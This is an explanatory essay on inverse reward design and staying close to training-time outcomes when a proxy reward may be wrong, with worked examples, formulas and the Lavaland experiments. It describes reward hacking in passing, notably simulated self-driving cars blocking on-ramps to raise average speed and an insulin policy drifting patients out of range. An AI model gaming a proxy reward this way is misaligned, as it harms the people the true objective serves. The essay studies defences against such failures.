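# Staying close to training-time outcomes when the reward may be wrong

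## What does it mean to stay close to training-time outcomes?

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to drive to a target. Its designer expects the ground to be grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell the two apart. She then writes a reward function (a rule that scores what the robot does) that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so she includes no penalty for it. The perception system was never trained on lava, so when the deployed robot comes to a patch of it, the system's output is meaningless, and so is the score that the reward function computes from that output. If the score happens to be high enough, the robot drives into the lava.

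Staying close to training-time outcomes refers to a family of remedies for this kind of failure. The robot treats the outcomes that its designer saw or planned for as a safe baseline and penalizes departures from them. Versions of this idea appear in robotics, in reinforcement learning from fixed data sets and in the training of language models, under different names and with different mathematics.

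### The robot's problem in formal terms

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts over time. The model has a set of states (for the robot, the cells of a grid map) and a set of actions (a move in one of four directions). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so it doesn't matter how the robot got to its cell. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. Rewards either stop counting after a fixed number of steps, as in the lava example, or shrink with every step by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1.

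A policy is the robot's rule for choosing moves, which gives the probability of choosing each direction in each cell. A trajectory is the sequence of cells the robot visits in one run. If moves can fail or the policy involves chance, one policy can produce many trajectories.

Features are quantities the designer has the robot measure along the way, such as dirt cells crossed, grass cells crossed and arrivals at the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of features. If $\phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals along a trajectory $\xi$ and $w$ lists the weights, the reward is $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. In one of their experiments, the designer's weights are +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, so a run that crosses six dirt cells and two grass cells and then reaches the target scores 0.6 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.2.

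Feature expectations are the averages of those totals over all the trajectories that a policy can produce. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined them for a learner that watches an expert (their running example is highway driving) and has no reward function to work from. With discounting, the feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ are

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right],$$

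where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. The value of the policy, meaning its expected total reward, is then just $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two robots with the same expected totals of dirt, grass and targets have the same value, whatever routes they took, so long as the reward really is a weighted sum of those features.

The occupancy measure keeps more detail. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

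$$u_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \,\mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\right].$$

For the robot, this is a heat map of the grid with a breakdown of the moves it made in each cell. Weighting each cell's features by the time the robot spent there and adding them up gives the feature totals. But the totals don't determine the heat map, because many heat maps give the same totals.

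The true reward captures what the designer wants, including that the robot should stay out of lava, but the robot never observes it. The proxy reward is the one she wrote down, or in other settings trained from human ratings, and it only approximates the true reward. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward. In a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues study, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles and the true reward is short commutes. Self-driving cars that maximize average speed block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

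The last term is the posterior over rewards, a probability distribution over what the true reward may be, given the proxy and the environment the designer built it for. In the robot example, the weight on grass is fairly certain, but the weight on lava could be almost anything, because it doesn't affect the robot's behaviour on a map without lava.

### Why the average reward is not cautious

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with such a posterior ignores its uncertainty if it picks the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over the candidates. The reward is linear in the weights, so the average of $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$ over all candidate weights equals $\bar{w} \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $\bar{w}$ is the mean weight vector. The robot therefore picks the same plan it would pick if it were certain that $\bar{w}$ was correct.

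A made-up example shows the danger of averaging over the posterior. Each step has a reward of −1. A shortcut to the target takes 6 steps, one of them over lava, and a detour over dirt takes 10. The posterior holds three equally likely weights for a lava cell: −30, 0 and +30. The shortcut is then worth −36, −6 or +24, which averages to −6. The detour is worth −10 under all three, so the averaging robot takes the shortcut. It would still do so if the 30s were 3,000s, because the mean would be the same. The robot would take the detour if the mean lava weight were negative enough, but the spread of the candidates would still have no effect on its choice.

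Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) tested this with a factory machine in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Replacing the machine's parts is expensive. Neglecting them is cheap on average, but the cost is uncertain, with a long tail of very bad cases that grows as the machine ages. The best plan for the mean of 2,000 sampled candidate reward functions was never to replace anything. A plan optimized only for the worst 1% of candidates always replaced the parts in the last of four stages of ageing, and sometimes in the two stages before that.

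Maximizing expected reward would be the standard choice if the posterior gave accurate odds and the candidate rewards measured the true stakes. But the robot's posterior on lava comes almost entirely from the prior its programmers chose, because the designer's tests provided no evidence about lava. It seems unwise to let an average based on that posterior decide whether the robot drives into something that may destroy it.

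A cautious robot therefore needs a rule that responds to the spread of the candidates. The simplest is worst-case planning, which chooses the plan whose lowest value across the candidate rewards is highest. In the example, the shortcut's lowest value is −36 and the detour's is −10, so the robot takes the detour. The choice can depend on which outcome counts as zero under each candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot planning this way also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unknown object in the road, where this much caution is reasonable, with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown floor pattern, where it mostly isn't.

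### What the designer vouched for

The designer judged her proxy reward on the maps where she expected the robot to work. She could see, or at least imagine, what the robot would do on those maps, and she kept the reward because she was content with the result. Her choice is good evidence that it is acceptable for the robot to reach the target with not many steps and little grass, but it is no evidence about lava. So when the candidate rewards disagree about a new plan, the robot has a reason to prefer a plan whose outcome resembles the ones she accepted. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that designers usually imagine a distribution of behaviour and write a reward that works for it. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for good traffic as long as people drive as they normally do.

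The argument depends on the designer having chosen a reward that works reasonably well in the situations she considered. Even then, it shows only that the familiar outcomes are acceptable, and some untried plan may well be better.

There are three main ways to stay close to training-time outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested one that subtracts the training-time feature totals from those of every new plan, so that a plan which reproduces the training outcome scores zero under every candidate reward. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the agent for its distance from a base policy that people already trust, such as a model of ordinary human driving. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set and can't try anything out, a common approach is pessimism, which values each policy at a lower bound that drops where there is less data.

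### Close in actions, in states or in feature totals

"Close" can refer to the actions the robot takes, the states it visits or the feature totals it accumulates. Two policies that choose exactly the same actions in the same environment also match in states and feature totals, but policies that choose nearly the same actions may not be close in either.

The robot patrols a dirt path beside a steep hollow. The hollow also has a dirt floor, and the robot can't climb out once it's in. At each step on the path, a trusted but slightly clumsy policy turns into the hollow with probability 1%, and a new policy does so with probability 2%. The two policies choose the same action on the path 98 or 99 times out of 100, so a measure of distance between actions shows almost no difference. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the trusted policy spends about 50% of its discounted time in the hollow, and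 the new one about 66%. Cutting the probabilities to 0.1% and 0.2% barely changes these shares if the robot also plans ten times further ahead (a discount factor of 0.999). They stay at roughly 50% and 67%, because the smaller difference in actions has more steps over which to add up.

Both policies in this example have the same feature totals, a discounted total of 100 dirt cells and no grass, because the features don't include whether the robot is stuck. If the designer minds having to retrieve a stuck robot, comparing states will reveal the problem, but comparing feature totals won't.

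The hollow is a simplified version of a four-state process that Laidlaw and colleagues built to show that closeness in actions can't guarantee good outcomes. They also found the effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets insulin doses and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at any one time, but over the course of treatment the simulated patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

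Closeness in states is thus the stricter standard in both comparisons. If two policies have nearly the same heat map, they also have nearly the same feature totals, provided that no cell has an enormous feature value. But the hollow shows that policies can have similar feature totals without having similar heat maps. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) makes the same point about learning from demonstrations. Several policies can match the expert's expected totals, so the learner needs another condition to choose between them.

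Feature totals still have a lot going for them when the reward is in doubt. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the feature expectations of two policies lie within a distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε under every weight vector of length 1 or less:

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The bound holds for all such weights at once, so the learner doesn't have to find out which candidate is the true one. A recent textbook treatment, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), draws the practical conclusion that matching the expert's totals can take the place of recovering the expert's reward. If the true reward also depends on something the features leave out, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the missing part. For a robot stuck in a hollow,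 that part could be most of what matters.

The guarantee also depends on the units. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that Abbeel and Ng tacitly assume that the scale of each feature is known, and gives an example in which a policy stays within ε of the expert's totals but performs arbitrarily worse. Suppose the robot logs its time in lava in hours. Thirty-six seconds in lava is then a difference of only 0.01, which looks negligible. The true weight per hour of lava would have to be far greater than the length of 1 that the bound allows, but the robot can't tell that from the totals.

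Feature totals have the advantage of carrying over to new maps. The cells of the training map don't exist on the map where the robot later works, so a heat map of one can't serve directly as a standard for the other. Totals of dirt, grass and lava mean the same thing on both. The training total for lava is zero, so a new route that crosses three lava cells is three away from the baseline, whatever the true weight on lava is.

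## How does inverse reward design decide which parts of a reward to trust?

A robot that has only the designer's list of weights can't tell which of them she thought about and which, like the weight on lava, made no difference in her tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the map on which she tested the weights to help distinguish them. They assume that a designer is likely to choose a proxy reward to the extent that it leads to behaviour in the training environment that scores well on the true reward. In inverse reward design, the robot uses this assumption to infer, from the proxy and the training map, which true rewards would have made that proxy a sensible choice.

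Inverse reward design is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward behind it. In inverse reward design, the robot observes a written reward function instead of behaviour. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a company that tests household robots in a warehouse set up to resemble the homes where they will work. Its engineers adjust the reward until the robots behave well in the warehouse, which corresponds to the training map.

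### The designer as an imperfect optimizer

The model starts with what the robot would do on the training map $\tilde M$ if it planned with the proxy weights $\tilde w$. It gives each trajectory $\xi$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde w \cdot \phi(\xi))$, so routes that score well on the proxy are likely but not certain. The training-time baseline, $\tilde\phi$, is the average of the feature totals over those trajectories. It represents the dirt, grass and target totals the designer could expect to see in her tests.

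The designer then chooses a proxy with probability

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right),$$

where $w^*$ stands for the true weights. The product $w^* \cdot \tilde\phi$ is how good the training behaviour really is, by her own lights. The number β expresses how good she is at choosing. If β is zero, she picks proxies at random and her choice reveals nothing. As β grows, she becomes ever more likely to pick a proxy whose training behaviour is the best available.

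Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over 10 dirt cells and a shorter one over 2 dirt cells and 4 grass cells. The designer can choose a proxy that sends the robot along the dirt route or one that sends it along the grass route, and she chooses the first. The robot considers two candidates for the true reward. Both give −1 for each dirt cell, but one gives −3 for each grass cell and the other gives −1. If grass is −3, the dirt route is worth −10 and the grass route −14. With β = 0.5, the designer would then pick the dirt proxy with probability $e^{-5}/(e^{-5}+e^{-7})$, or about 88%. If grass is −1, the grass route is worth −6, and she would pick the dirt proxy about 12% of the time. If the robot started with even odds, it now assigns about 88% probability to the candidate in which grass is −3. With β = 2, it would assign that candidate more than 99.9%.

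### Comparing the proxy with the alternatives

The denominator in that example was a sum over the proxies she could have written. In general, the posterior is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi')\, d\tilde w',$$

where $P(w)$ is the prior and $\tilde\phi'$ stands for the training totals that some other proxy $\tilde w'$ would have produced. The normalizing constant $\tilde Z(w)$ measures how well all those other proxies would have done if $w$ were the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the way people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners assume that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

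Leaving the constant out would favour candidates that give high rewards to every trajectory. If the candidate with a penalty of 3 for grass also gave a bonus of 20 for reaching the target, the two routes would be worth 10 and 6. The top of the fraction would be about 22,000 times larger, although the bonus doesn't affect which route is better. The constant would grow by the same factor, so the answer would still be 88%. Adding a fixed amount to the feature totals of every training trajectory cancels out in the same way.

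The constant is very hard to compute because the integral covers every proxy the designer might have written, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out what it would have led to. Five weights with ten possible values each already give 100,000 proxies. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) saves some of this work by storing the trajectories for each proxy and reusing them for every candidate true reward, but the robot still needs a policy for each proxy.

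Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. One is to sample a limited number of proxies, plan for each and add up the results:

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(w \cdot \phi_w) + \sum_{i} \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_i).$$

Here $\phi_i$ holds the training totals for the $i$-th sampled proxy, and $\phi_w$ holds the totals the robot would get by optimizing the candidate $w$ itself. They found by experiment that including the candidate helped. This makes sense, because a small random sample can easily miss the behaviour that is best under $w$, and then the constant comes out too low and the candidate looks too likely. (The published formula has no β in the first term, which may be a slip.)

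The other shortcut replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over trajectories:

$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi))\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}.$$

The robot now compares the training outcome with everything it could have done on the map and no longer needs to plan separately for every proxy.

### A reward function as β demonstrations

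The constant in this second version comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains, that method looks for a distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's feature expectations and is otherwise as random as possible. The solution gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) writes out the resulting log-likelihood for a set of demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$:

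$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(w \cdot \phi(\xi_i) - \log \sum_{\xi'} \exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi'))\right).$$

If there are β demonstrations whose average feature totals are $\tilde\phi$, the sum becomes β times $w \cdot \tilde\phi$, minus β times the logarithm of the total over all trajectories. This is the logarithm of the approximate posterior above, up to a constant and before any prior.

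So the robot can discard the proxy once it has used it to solve the training map. It computes the feature totals of the solution, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated behaviour with those totals β times. β is set higher when the designer is assumed to be better at reward design. With β = 2, the robot in the two-route example acts as if it had watched her drive over the dirt twice.

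The slope of the log-likelihood equals β times the difference between $\tilde\phi$ and the feature expectations under the candidate weights. Leaving the prior aside, the best-fitting candidates are therefore those that would reproduce the training totals on the training map. The proxy affects the posterior only through the outcome it produced on that map, so two proxies with grass weights of −0.2 and −2 lead to the same posterior if they send the robot along the same training routes with the same frequencies. This is also true of the exact formula, in which $\tilde w$ appears only through $\tilde\phi$.

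Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot to treat two rewards as equally likely if they would produce similar training behaviour, whichever of them the designer wrote down. This discards some information. If the designer puts a weight of −100 on deep water, although her training map has no deep water, she has presumably thought about it and wants the robot to stay out of it. The model doesn't use the −100, because it had no effect on what the robot did in training.

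### Why the lava weight stays open

Suppose each candidate in the two-route example also has a weight on lava, which may be −30, 0 or +30. Both routes cross zero lava cells, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in both the numerator and the normalizing constant. If the lava weight is independent of the grass weight under the prior, its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, and three values that were equally likely before the robot saw the proxy are still equally likely afterwards.

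It matters that the map had no lava. Suppose it had also offered a third route, over 5 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, and a proxy that would have sent the robot along it, but the designer still chose the dirt route. If lava were worth +30, the third route would be worth 25 and she would almost never have passed it up. With grass costing 3 and β at 0.5 as before, the robot would put about 92% probability on a lava weight of −30, 8% on zero and practically none on +30. The training total for lava is zero whether the robot avoided lava or the map had none, so it is the normalizing constant that distinguishes the two cases.

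A weight can also remain uncertain when its feature is present in training. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a designer who writes a reward for a flight-shopping agent, with −1 for each dollar and −5 for each stop. In her test the agent picks a $7 nonstop flight, which is what she wanted. She would also pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgot to include that. The agent would pick the $7 flight with or without the missing penalty, so her proxy doesn't reveal this preference, and the agent later buys a cheap overnight flight. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that in general many different weights lead to policies with the same expected feature counts.

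More training maps help if they differ in relevant ways. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) extends the likelihood to a set of environments by summing the true value of the proxy's behaviour across them. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the robot treats each proxy as independent evidence about the same true reward. In either scheme, one map with a tempting patch of lava could determine the weight on lava, but someone has to think of including lava in a map.

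All of this depends on the assumed connection between the proxy and the map. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the proxy as a random approximation of an unknown true reward, but it assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. Under that model, where the designer tested would give a robot no reason to trust the grass weight more than the lava weight.

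The prior determines how bad the worst candidate is where the map provides no evidence. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his team used a Gaussian prior because they were "being lazy", and that a better prior would have heavy tails to allow for catastrophic failures. Filan replied that heavy tails wouldn't be enough if they were symmetric, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the bad tail should be heavy. He argues for risk-averse planning partly because it guards against such failures without anyone having to specify that tail exactly.

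### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on Lavaland, a grid version of the lava example with randomly generated maps in which neighbouring cells tended to match. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, which kept the ratio of dirt to grass the same. They compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and one of the two shortcuts, and measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

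The robots that used inverse reward design sampled reward weights from the posterior and planned for the worst sample. In a preliminary comparison, choosing the worst sample separately at each step was more reliable than choosing one for the whole route, probably because a single sample would have to be pessimistic about every type of terrain at once. The comparison also tested several reference points, and the training feature totals did best.

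In the two simpler versions, the robot has indicator features, sensors that directly report the type of terrain. One version gives it an indicator for lava that never came on during training. The other gives it two sensors, each of which can report dirt, grass or target. The sensors always agree in training, so only the sum of their two weights for each terrain affects the robot's behaviour there. A proxy that puts its whole target weight on the second sensor is therefore no more likely to be right than one that puts it on the first. On the test map, the first sensor reports lava as grass and the second reports it as a target. If the proxy relies on the second sensor, a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava to collect its reward. The worst-case planner also takes into account the candidate rewards that rely on the first sensor, so it goes to a cell that both sensors report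 as a target.

Robots using inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot in both versions. The published results are in a bar chart without numbers, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

These versions are fairly easy because the robot can detect lava, or at least a disagreement between its sensors, and only lacks a trustworthy weight for it. In the harder versions, the robot gets 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance depend on the terrain, and none of the 50 is a lava indicator. The designer has the same rewards in mind as before (+1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass) and can turn them into a proxy in two ways. She can fit a linear regression from the raw numbers to those rewards, using 1,000 examples of the three terrains, or she can train a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass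 or target and attach the rewards to the labels.

With raw observations, the results were much like those with indicators, and the robot avoided lava that it had no sensor for. A rough count of dimensions suggests why. If we ignore noise, the three familiar terrains give only three average readings in a 50-dimensional space, so training behaviour can constrain the weights in at most three directions and leaves at least 47 unconstrained. Unless the average lava reading is a linear combination of the other three, part of it lies in the unconstrained directions. The candidates therefore disagree about lava cells, and the worst-case planner avoids them.

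Classifier features were much harder for all the robots, including the literal one. The classifier labels every lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and one lava cell labelled as a target is enough to lead the robot into lava. If a map has five lava cells and each is labelled at random, the chance that at least one becomes a target is $1-(2/3)^5$, or about 87%. Inverse reward design was also harder because the training behaviour came from planning over the labels, which are a non-linear function of the 50 raw numbers. The method had to find linear rewards that would reproduce this behaviour before it could identify where those rewards disagree. The first step was much easier when the proxy was already linear in the raw numbers.

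The share of runs that touch lava is a narrow measure. A robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score, and the measure doesn't record how far the cautious robots detoured. The designer was also simulated. The proxies in the indicator versions were drawn at random, and the researchers fixed the target rewards in the harder versions. The experiments are decent evidence that the posterior leaves the lava weight uncertain and that a worst-case planner can use that uncertainty, but they can't show that human designers choose rewards the way the model assumes.

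### Where the model can be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method will do badly unless the prior includes the true reward or something close to it, and they see linear rewards as a key limitation. They mention a robot that encodes terrain as red, green and blue values. If grass is pure green, lava is pure red and the target is yellow (red plus green), a linear reward that gives grass −0.2 and the target +1 must give red a weight of 1.2. Every candidate that matches the designer's values for grass and the target therefore gives lava a higher reward than the target. Worst-case planning offers no protection, because these candidates all give lava the same reward. Mindermann and colleagues show that the candidates don't have to be linear even if the designer's proxies are. By asking a simulated designer a series of well-chosen questions, they inferred rewards with hundreds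 of interaction terms.

Inverse reward design is also limited by the planning its inference requires. Solving a small grid takes little time, but training a single policy in a complex environment may take a long time, and the sampling shortcut requires a policy for every sampled proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped that approximate planners would help.

Finally, inverse reward design uses a single, simple model of the designer's mistakes. The model allows for random errors, but a designer may be consistently biased, and the researchers planned studies of this with people. Suppose she always underestimates how much damage the robot does to grass. On her training maps, the robot then crosses lawns it should have gone around, and she approves. The robot treats this as β demonstrations of good driving, so the more it trusts her (the higher β is), the more certain it becomes that crossing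 the lawn is fine.

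## Why does worst-case planning need a reference point?

If the posterior leaves the lava weight uncertain, the robot still needs a way to choose a plan. A worst-case planner compares plans by their lowest scores across the candidate reward functions, so it needs a zero point from which to measure those scores. In an appendix on planning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the choice of zero can change which plan this planner picks, though it doesn't affect a robot that plans for the average reward.

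### Moving the zero

In a small made-up example, a robot chooses between action 1, with features (1, 0), and action 2, with features (0, 1). The posterior contains two candidate weight vectors, (3, 1) and (2, 3). Action 1 is worth 3 under the first vector and 2 under the second, while action 2 is worth 1 under the first and 3 under the second. The lowest value is 2 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, so a worst-case planner takes action 1.

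Subtracting (0, 1) from the features of both actions leaves the difference between them unchanged, but action 2 now has features (0, 0) and is worth 0 under both candidates. Action 1 has features (1, −1) and is worth 2 or −1. The lowest values are now −1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so the worst-case planner takes action 2. A robot that plans for the average uses the mean weights (2.5, 2) and prefers action 1 by 0.5 both before and after the subtraction.

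If we add a constant $c$ to the features of every plan, the worst-case score of a plan $\xi$ becomes

$$\min_i \left[\,w_i \cdot \phi(\xi) + w_i \cdot c\,\right].$$

The extra amount $w_i \cdot c$ is the same for every plan but differs between candidates, so it can change which candidate is worst for a given plan. If we average over the candidates first, every plan gets the same extra amount, so their order can't change.

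An action whose features are all zero has an advantage, because it is worth 0 under every candidate and the other action wins only if it is worth more than 0 under every candidate. If we subtract (1, 0) instead, action 1's features become zero and it wins, since action 2 is then worth −2 or 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary. A robot that measures its height from sea level instead of from the floor has only added a constant to one feature, and that shouldn't change its plans.

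The posterior can't determine where the zero of the reward should be, because adding a constant to the reward of every training route doesn't change the inference. For the same reason, if every route on the training map reaches the target exactly once, training provides no evidence about how much the target is worth. This doesn't matter when the robot compares two new routes that both reach the target, but it does when the robot compares one of them with doing nothing.

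An arbitrary zero can also make a robot with only one reward function behave badly. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated ground vehicle on demonstrations that stayed almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. Ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gave grass a weight of −0.304 and left mud at its starting value of zero, so mud ranked above grass. On one of the three test routes, about 90% of the vehicle's path was through mud.

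Their remedy gives a terrain the lowest allowed weight if the uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold, and its average weight otherwise. The vehicle avoided mud entirely on two of the three routes, and on one of these its path was about 60% longer than under the ordinary method. It always used the average weight for mud, never the worst case, because the uncertainty about mud was 0.98 with one prior and 0.80 with the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold was 0.99. Because the demonstrations contained no mud, this average mostly reflects the prior and the range of weights the researchers allowed (−2 to 1). With a threshold of 0.95 and the uniform prior, grass and mud would both have received −2, and the method would not have distinguished between them.

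### What the robot falls back on

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot should compare each plan's reward with a reference reward. Under candidate reward $w_i$, a plan $\xi$ scores $w_i \cdot \phi(\xi) - c_i$, where $c_i$ is the reference reward. They tried three choices of $c_i$.

If the initial state is the reference point, it is worth zero under every candidate reward function. When the candidates differ widely, the robot tries to stay there.

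If the reference is the training feature counts, $c_i$ is $w_i \cdot \tilde\phi$, the value of the training-time baseline under the candidate reward $w_i$. A robot that is uncertain about the reward then tries to reproduce the feature counts that the proxy led to on the training map.

The remaining choice is the log-normalizer of the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories,

$$c_i = \log \int \exp(w_i \cdot \phi(\xi))\, d\xi,$$

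which turns a plan's score into the logarithm of its probability under $w_i$. The robot has no particular outcome to return to here. It looks for a route that compares fairly well with the other routes on the map under every candidate. Large rewards dominate the integral, so the score is roughly the amount by which a route falls short of the best one available.

An example with three features (target reached, steps taken, lava cells crossed) shows how much the choice matters. The posterior contains two candidates, A = (10, −1, 0) and B = (7, −1, −20). On the training map, the robot reached the target in 6 steps without touching lava, so the training counts are (1, 6, 0). On the new map, it can take a shortcut over one lava cell (1, 4, 1), take a detour (1, 8, 0), or stay put (0, 0, 0).

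| Plan | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case, staying put as zero | Worst case, training counts as zero | Worst case, log-normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 6 | −17 | −17 | −18 | −17.3 |
| Detour | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −4.0 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6.0 |

If staying put counts as zero, the robot stays put. The detour's 8 steps subtract 8 from the reward, and under B the target adds only 7, so the trip might score below zero.

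The training outcome is worth 10 − 6 = 4 under A and 7 − 6 = 1 under B. After the robot subtracts those amounts, the detour scores −2 under both candidates, because it differs from the training outcome only by two extra steps, and the penalty per step is the same under A and B. The disagreement about the target therefore no longer affects the detour's score. Staying put scores −4 under A, because the robot gives up a trip worth 4. The shortcut scores −18 under B. The robot takes the detour because it has the best worst-case score.

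The drawback of this improvement is that staying put is 1 point better than the detour if B is the true reward. The detour scores higher under the training counts because they make a completed trip the baseline, so the robot loses points for not making one. That is reasonable if the designer wanted the trips she saw in testing, and she presumably did.

Using the log-normalizer as the reference also leads to the detour here, but it is vulnerable to overly optimistic candidates. A training map without lava can't rule out a candidate such as C = (10, −1, 20), which gives lava a high reward. Under C, the shortcut is worth 26, the detour falls 24 short of that, and staying put falls 26 short. Adding C leaves the shortcut's worst case at −17.3, which is now the best of the three, so the robot drives into the lava. With the training counts as the reference, adding C doesn't change any of the three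 worst cases, and the robot still takes the detour.

The training feature counts did best in the preliminary trial, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran on two versions of Lavaland, one with a lava indicator and one with two sensors. They attribute this to the similarity between the test maps and the training map. Lava was new, but the robot could usually still find a route like the ones available in training. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. They ran the trial to choose a planner for experiments in the same small world, so it is weak evidence about other environments.

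A later project without a training baseline had the problem of staying put. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) had a robot on a 12 × 12 grid learn its reward by repeatedly questioning a simulated human. While learning, it planned with either each cell's worst reward across a set of sampled candidates or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance. In his example routes, both planners tended to keep the robot close to the start. He calls the general problem "blindness to success", meaning that the robot's planning can give certainty so much weight that it neglects the goal. He didn't test a training baseline on the same maps, so it's unclear how much one would have helped.

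### One worst case for each step, or one for the route

The other choice in the appendix mattered even more in the trial. The robot can look for the candidate that is worst for the whole route, or look for a new worst candidate at every step:

$$\max_\xi \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_{t} \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(s_t).$$

The step-by-step rule is at least as pessimistic as the whole-route rule, because it can combine the worst parts of several candidates. Suppose a map has both lava and thin ice, and the sample contains two candidates. One gives lava +25 and ice −20, and the other gives lava −20 and ice +25. A route that crosses one cell of each scores +5 under both candidates, so the whole-route rule scores it +5. The step-by-step rule uses the lower value for each cell, which is −20 both times, and scores the route −40.

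The step-by-step rule was more reliable in the trial, probably because it needs only one pessimistic sample for each type of terrain, rather than a single sample that is pessimistic about all of them. As a rough illustration, suppose there are ten samples and four unfamiliar terrains, and each terrain's weight in each sample is independently and equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that every terrain has a negative weight in at least one sample is $(1 - 1/2^{10})^4$, or about 99.6%. The chance that at least one sample has negative weights for all four is $1 - (15/16)^{10}$, or about 48%.

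The step-by-step rule is also easier to plan with, because it gives every cell a fixed score that an ordinary planning algorithm can use. The whole-route score can't be split into separate scores for cells, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest optimizing it with linear programming. But the step-by-step rule can penalize the robot for disasters that can't happen together. If the robot knew that exactly one of lava and ice was dangerous, the −40 in the example would be too harsh.

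The reference point must also match the worst-case rule. A robot that takes the minimum at every step needs a zero point for the reward of a single step, so the training reference becomes the average feature value on the training map.

### Measuring the apprentice against the expert

The same subtraction appeared ten years earlier in work on learning from demonstrations. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, consider an apprentice who knows the features but not their weights, and who can watch an expert. The apprentice solves

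$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \left[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\right],$$

where $\mu_E$ is the expert's feature expectations and $\psi$ is a mixed policy, which picks one ordinary policy at random at the start and sticks with it. The weights can't be negative and they add up to 1. There is no posterior, so every such weight vector counts, however implausible it is.

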